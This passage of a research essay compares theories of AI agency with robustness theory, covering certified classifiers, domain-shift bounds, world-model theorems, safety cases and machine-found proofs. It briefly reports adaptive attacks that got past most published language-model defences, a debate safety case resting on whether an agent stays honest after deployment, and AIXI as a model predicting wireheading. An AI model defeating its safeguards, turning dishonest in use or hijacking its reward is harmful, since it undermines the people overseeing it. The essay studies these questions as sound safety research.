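Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The label loses the most probability if it covers everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. In that case its probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which is above 1/2 as long as $r<R$. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to a network of any size.

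Progress in certified robustness is easy to measure. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71%. But an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly across them moves each value by only a third of one brightness step out of 255. The certificates don't cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

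Other theorems concern how much ordinary accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a classification task with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1, adding them up gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 reverses their averages, and the same classifier is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this task any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. Using only the strong clue gives 95% in both cases. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in common image collections, pictures of different classes differ by much more than the changes attackers make. A classifier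 that is both accurate and robust therefore exists for those collections, even if current training doesn't find it.

Data can also shift without an attacker. Suppose a classifier $h$ learns from one source of data, $S$, and has to work on another, $T$. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_S(h)+d+\lambda.$$

Here $d$ is the most that the rate of disagreement between two permitted classifiers can change from one source to the other, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single permitted classifier can achieve on both. If $h$ has an error of 2% on the old data, $d$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 3%, its error on the new data is at most 15%. The proof compares $h$ with the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The two disagree on $S$ only where one of them is wrong, and moving to $T$ adds at most $d$ to their disagreement. Unlabelled data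 is enough to estimate $d$, but $\lambda$ depends on the correct labels in the new setting. Assuming that $\lambda$ is small, like assuming realizability, means assuming that the learner can represent a good enough rule.

We can infer much less from these results about systems that work in ordinary language. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompts designed to make language models misbehave. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

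Testing also can't rule out very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, ten million random tests will find nothing 99% of the time, and it takes about three billion clean tests to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out a plan to estimate such rates from a model's structure. Christiano and Hilton developed heuristic estimators at the same organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers would track the structure that training adds to the model and use it to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it, without needing an example of the failure. Winer calls this a hoped-for pipeline, and several of its parts are still research problems.

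### The two records side by side

Hardly anyone has directly compared how fast the two fields are advancing. The closest comparison comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded MIRI. In 2017, its staff observed that academic researchers had taken up error tolerance and value specification from MIRI's agenda but had shown little interest in reliable agent design. Academic interest doesn't measure progress, so any comparison of progress has to rest on the fields' results.

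| Measure | Theories of agency | Theories of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Cooperation by proof (2014), logical induction and the grain of truth (2016), agents that predict themselves (2023–2026) | Shifted data (2010), accuracy trade-offs (2018), certificates (2019), heavy-tailed proxies (2024), learning with credal sets (2025) |
| Methods a computer can run | Logical inductors and BRIAs are computable but impractical, and reflective oracles are not computable | Smoothing runs on large image classifiers, and infra-Bayesian learners run on very small problems |
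| Use on real systems | No leading system uses one as a component | Certified image classifiers, and penalties that limit how far training moves a language model |

Agency theory is arguably ahead on theorems. In 2014, MIRI's agenda listed as an open question what a good reasoner under logical uncertainty would be like, and two years later logical induction gave an answer. Robustness theory has made no comparable progress on its basic questions, and several of its main results show that a goal is impossible or requires trade-offs. Robustness is ahead on the other two measures, though mostly for narrow tasks such as labelling images.

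Progress on theories of agency looks slow when compared with progress in AI itself. A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation* explained that MIRI gave up on reliable agent design because the conceptual work was slow and, as systems based on language models improved, its researchers stopped expecting to finish in time.

### The case that the lead exists only on paper

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to help review five MIRI papers on reliable design. Some reviewers found some of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the work overall had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research. The following year, the head of its technical AI safety work estimated that if such theories matured and little other alignment research took place, there was a 20%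 chance they would significantly help people build aligned systems. The estimate fell to about 10% after accounting for the other research that would take place.

One reason was that nobody seemed to have used a complete set of axioms for reasoning, such as those behind AIXI, to predict or repair a fault in a real AI system. Another was that training AI systems on human reasoning looked more promising. That judgement has held up, since developers have built their leading systems largely by training on human text. A third reason, that few AI researchers championed the work, is weaker evidence, because the same assessment called MIRI's decision theory a significant step forward for philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

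Richard Ngo doubts what he calls realism about rationality, roughly the view that intelligence has a simple, general theory of the kind physics has. A defender had compared the search for such a theory to early astronomy, where the people who expected simple laws of planetary motion were eventually right, even though their first guess, circles, was wrong. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe in equations. He argued that people looking for elegant equations to explain happiness or the success of start-ups might spend a long time on unjustified simplifications while others learned by experiment.

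The dispute returned in August 2025, when Alex Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to the work. Altair's reasons are that powerful agents don't exist yet, that building one to study would be too dangerous, and that researchers don't understand the facts they already have. Altair's model for the work is computer science, where a good definition of computation let Alan Turing and others prove a great deal about computers before anyone built one. Theorists have since done the same for quantum computers.

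An anonymous commenter answered that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions. Humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like and available for study. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to expect it to describe the first powerful AI systems. The commenter added that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. A commenter called aysja replied that Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Landauer's limit on the energy needed for computing and Turing's machines all came from thinking about first principles. The first commenter answered that scientists then tested such ideas against the world and discarded many of them.

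Both sides overstate how far these theories are from experiment. For example, Bell and colleagues' theorem predicts that ordinary reinforcement learners will take both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem, which can be checked on a laptop. The comparison with computation is harder to settle. Much of the confidence in Turing's definition came from finding that several independent definitions were equivalent. Theories of agency have not converged in this way, since evidential, causal and functional decision theory still recommend different actions. Logical uncertainty best supports the optimists, because one criterion implies many properties that researchers had proposed separately.

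### Clarity as the aim

Many defenders of this research say its critics judge it by the wrong standard. *My take on agent foundations*, a 2018 essay, calls it a misconception that the goal is to build an AI with one module for decision theory and another for logical induction. On this view, the important part of logical induction is the criterion, and the algorithm only shows that something can meet it. A future AI built from neural networks might meet the same criterion while looking nothing like a market, and the criterion would define exactly what it means for a reasoner not to be stuck in a mistake forever.

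The essay also expressed the hope that such criteria would let people verify AI systems. A commenter replied that formal verification isn't a key motivation, and that the point is for developers to know what they are doing at all. Soares had made the same point by comparing AI researchers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. The commenter was right to play down verification, because the logical induction criterion concerns only the long run, so no finite period of observation could show that a real system violates it.

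*Modeling versus Implementation* distinguishes two uses of a theory. An implementer wants to eventually turn the theory into code, as the essay's author believes Demski and Kosoy hope to do with updateless and infra-Bayesian agents. A modeller uses the theory to predict what other systems will do. AIXI is useless as a design, but as a model of a very capable reward-seeker it predicts wireheading. The essay concedes that such models are better at showing why a safety plan would fail than at showing that one would work. Showing that a plan works requires knowing that the model still holds when the agent becomes far more intelligent.

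A commenter suggested placing theories on a spectrum by how closely they match the systems people run. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact code they run. Further along, the code is close in concept to an algorithm with proven properties, and further still it is only inspired by one, as deep Q-networks are by simple Q-learning. AIXI is at the far end, where the model bears little resemblance to the system. Randomised smoothing is at the near end, because its guarantee covers the classifier people use. Most theories of embedded agency are near AIXI, so the theorems that put them ahead are about models rather than running systems, though these models can still be valuable as warnings.

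### Theorems that apply to trained agents

A few recent results about agency hold for any system that performs well, including a neural network. They concern world models. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is used for everything from learned simulators to video generators. In these theorems, it means a set of probabilities for what happens next.

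In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have a causal model of it. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which will cool a cold room further because it has no model of what its output does. The theorem covers agents that do nearly as well as possible under every change of a certain kind, and that know which change is in force.

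The proof finds the points at which such an agent switches decisions. Suppose one drug cures half of all patients, and another works only on carriers of a certain gene. You tell the agent what share of patients carry the gene, and it recommends the drug that will cure more patients. If it switches to the second drug when the share passes 62.5%, it must be treating that drug as curing 80% of carriers, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Enough of these switches reveal the whole causal model, except in rare cases such as exact ties. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has a proportionally small error.

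This theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that matter. Richens, Everitt and David Abel removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models* (2025), which concerns agents that pursue goals over many steps. For example, an agent might push a door that opens with an unknown probability, and be offered a choice of two goals for its next 100 pushes, that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. A competent agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is low and "at most $r$" when $r$ is high. If it switches when $r$ is about 70, the probability is about 0.7. According to Levine, even for agents that usually fail, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for goals with $n$ parts, so making the goals four times as long halves the error.

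That result assumed an agent that sees the whole state of its environment, never chooses at random and meets the required standard on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, released in February 2026, extended it to hidden states and randomness. A paper by Aran Nayebi the following month also relaxed the last assumption, requiring the agent to meet a standard only on average across goals. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, explains the argument using bets. Suppose two equally common situations look the same now, but an event has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other because of something that happened earlier. An agent that remembers what happened wins 90% of its bets on the event, while an agent that doesn't remember wins 50%. If an agent's win rate is on average only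 4 percentage points below the best possible, it can be confusing the two situations at most a tenth of the time.

Nayebi also shows the limits of the argument. Success at one-step goals doesn't require a world model, which is why a thermostat can do without one. When part of the world is hidden, different hidden rules can produce the same observations, so an agent may need to know only the observable consequences of its actions.

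These theorems answer the complaint that theories of agency are irrelevant to real systems. But they don't show how the agent stores its model, and the 2024 result assumes that the observer already knows what the agent wants. According to Levine, we don't yet know how many experiments it takes to recover the model when the observer sees only individual choices. The agents are also all dualistic, so they don't face the difficulties that Emmy has and Alexei doesn't.

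Peter Bloem reported in 2025 that pretraining a neural network on the output of random computations, a practical stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, improves its later predictions of real data such as text. This is good evidence that the prior describes something useful about prediction. But the prior dates from 1964 and is as dualistic as AIXI, so its success is little evidence of how fast newer work on embedded agents is advancing.

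### Do safety cases depend on theories of agency?

Engineers who want to use a dangerous system often have to produce a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Long (November 2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argued that safety cases for very capable AI run into unsolved scientific problems, and that theorists of agency study these same problems.

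Long explains that a safety case begins with a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks the designer is responsible for are left unaddressed. If it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things nobody can control. Engineers then specify the conditions the system will operate in and argue that it is safe under them.

An embedded agent could make both steps difficult. If an AI agent can write programs, copy itself or give instructions to other agents, it is unclear whether the programs, copies and other agents belong inside the boundary. The agent may also change the conditions it operates in. But engineers could still draw the boundary according to who is responsible for what, as they usually do, without a theory of what an agent is.

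*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what else such an argument needs. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a judge spot mistakes. The sketch rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that its setting can tolerate some errors. The third claim, about what happens when the data shift, and the fourth, about how much error is acceptable, both belong to robustness. Long is right that safety cases for advanced AI depend on unsolved science, but much of that science is not about agency.

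### Are the fields merging?

The theorem of Richens and Everitt belongs to both fields because it derives a fact about agents from an assumption about robustness. Infra-Bayesianism began as a theory of agents and now produces regret bounds of the kind that robustness researchers want. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, plans to combine the two kinds of work, using cryptography as its model. It counts four things as progress: precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with guarantees, proofs that some goals are impossible, and results on whether guarantees still hold in combined systems. Roth's autumn 2026 graduate course, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers calibration, regret, debate and the off-switch game together.

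But none of the course's five main topics is about agents that reason about themselves. Agency theory is merging with robustness in its work on learning and incentives, while Löb's theorem, logical counterfactuals and reflective oracles remain largely separate. Merging too quickly is also a risk. At a December 2025 workshop, Conitzer asked in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

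Machine-found proofs may change whether theories of agency advance faster than theories of robustness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the start-up Resolution used AI agents to formalise a major theorem of geometry that it needs for a theory of how neural networks learn. A researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan. The agents then produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has used the result to extend parts of the theory.

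As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. The tool may correctly prove a weaker statement than its user intended, and no proof checker can detect this, because the fault is in the definition of the task. Levine argues that such early choices are critical to safety, and that making them requires philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians.

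Automated theorem proving would help robustness theory most where the theory already has a good definition, as it does for the size of a change to an image. Nobody has a comparable measure of which changes to a request in English should leave the answer unchanged. Theories of agency have the same problem with logical counterfactuals, since a machine could prove theorems about any proposed definition without showing that the definition is right.
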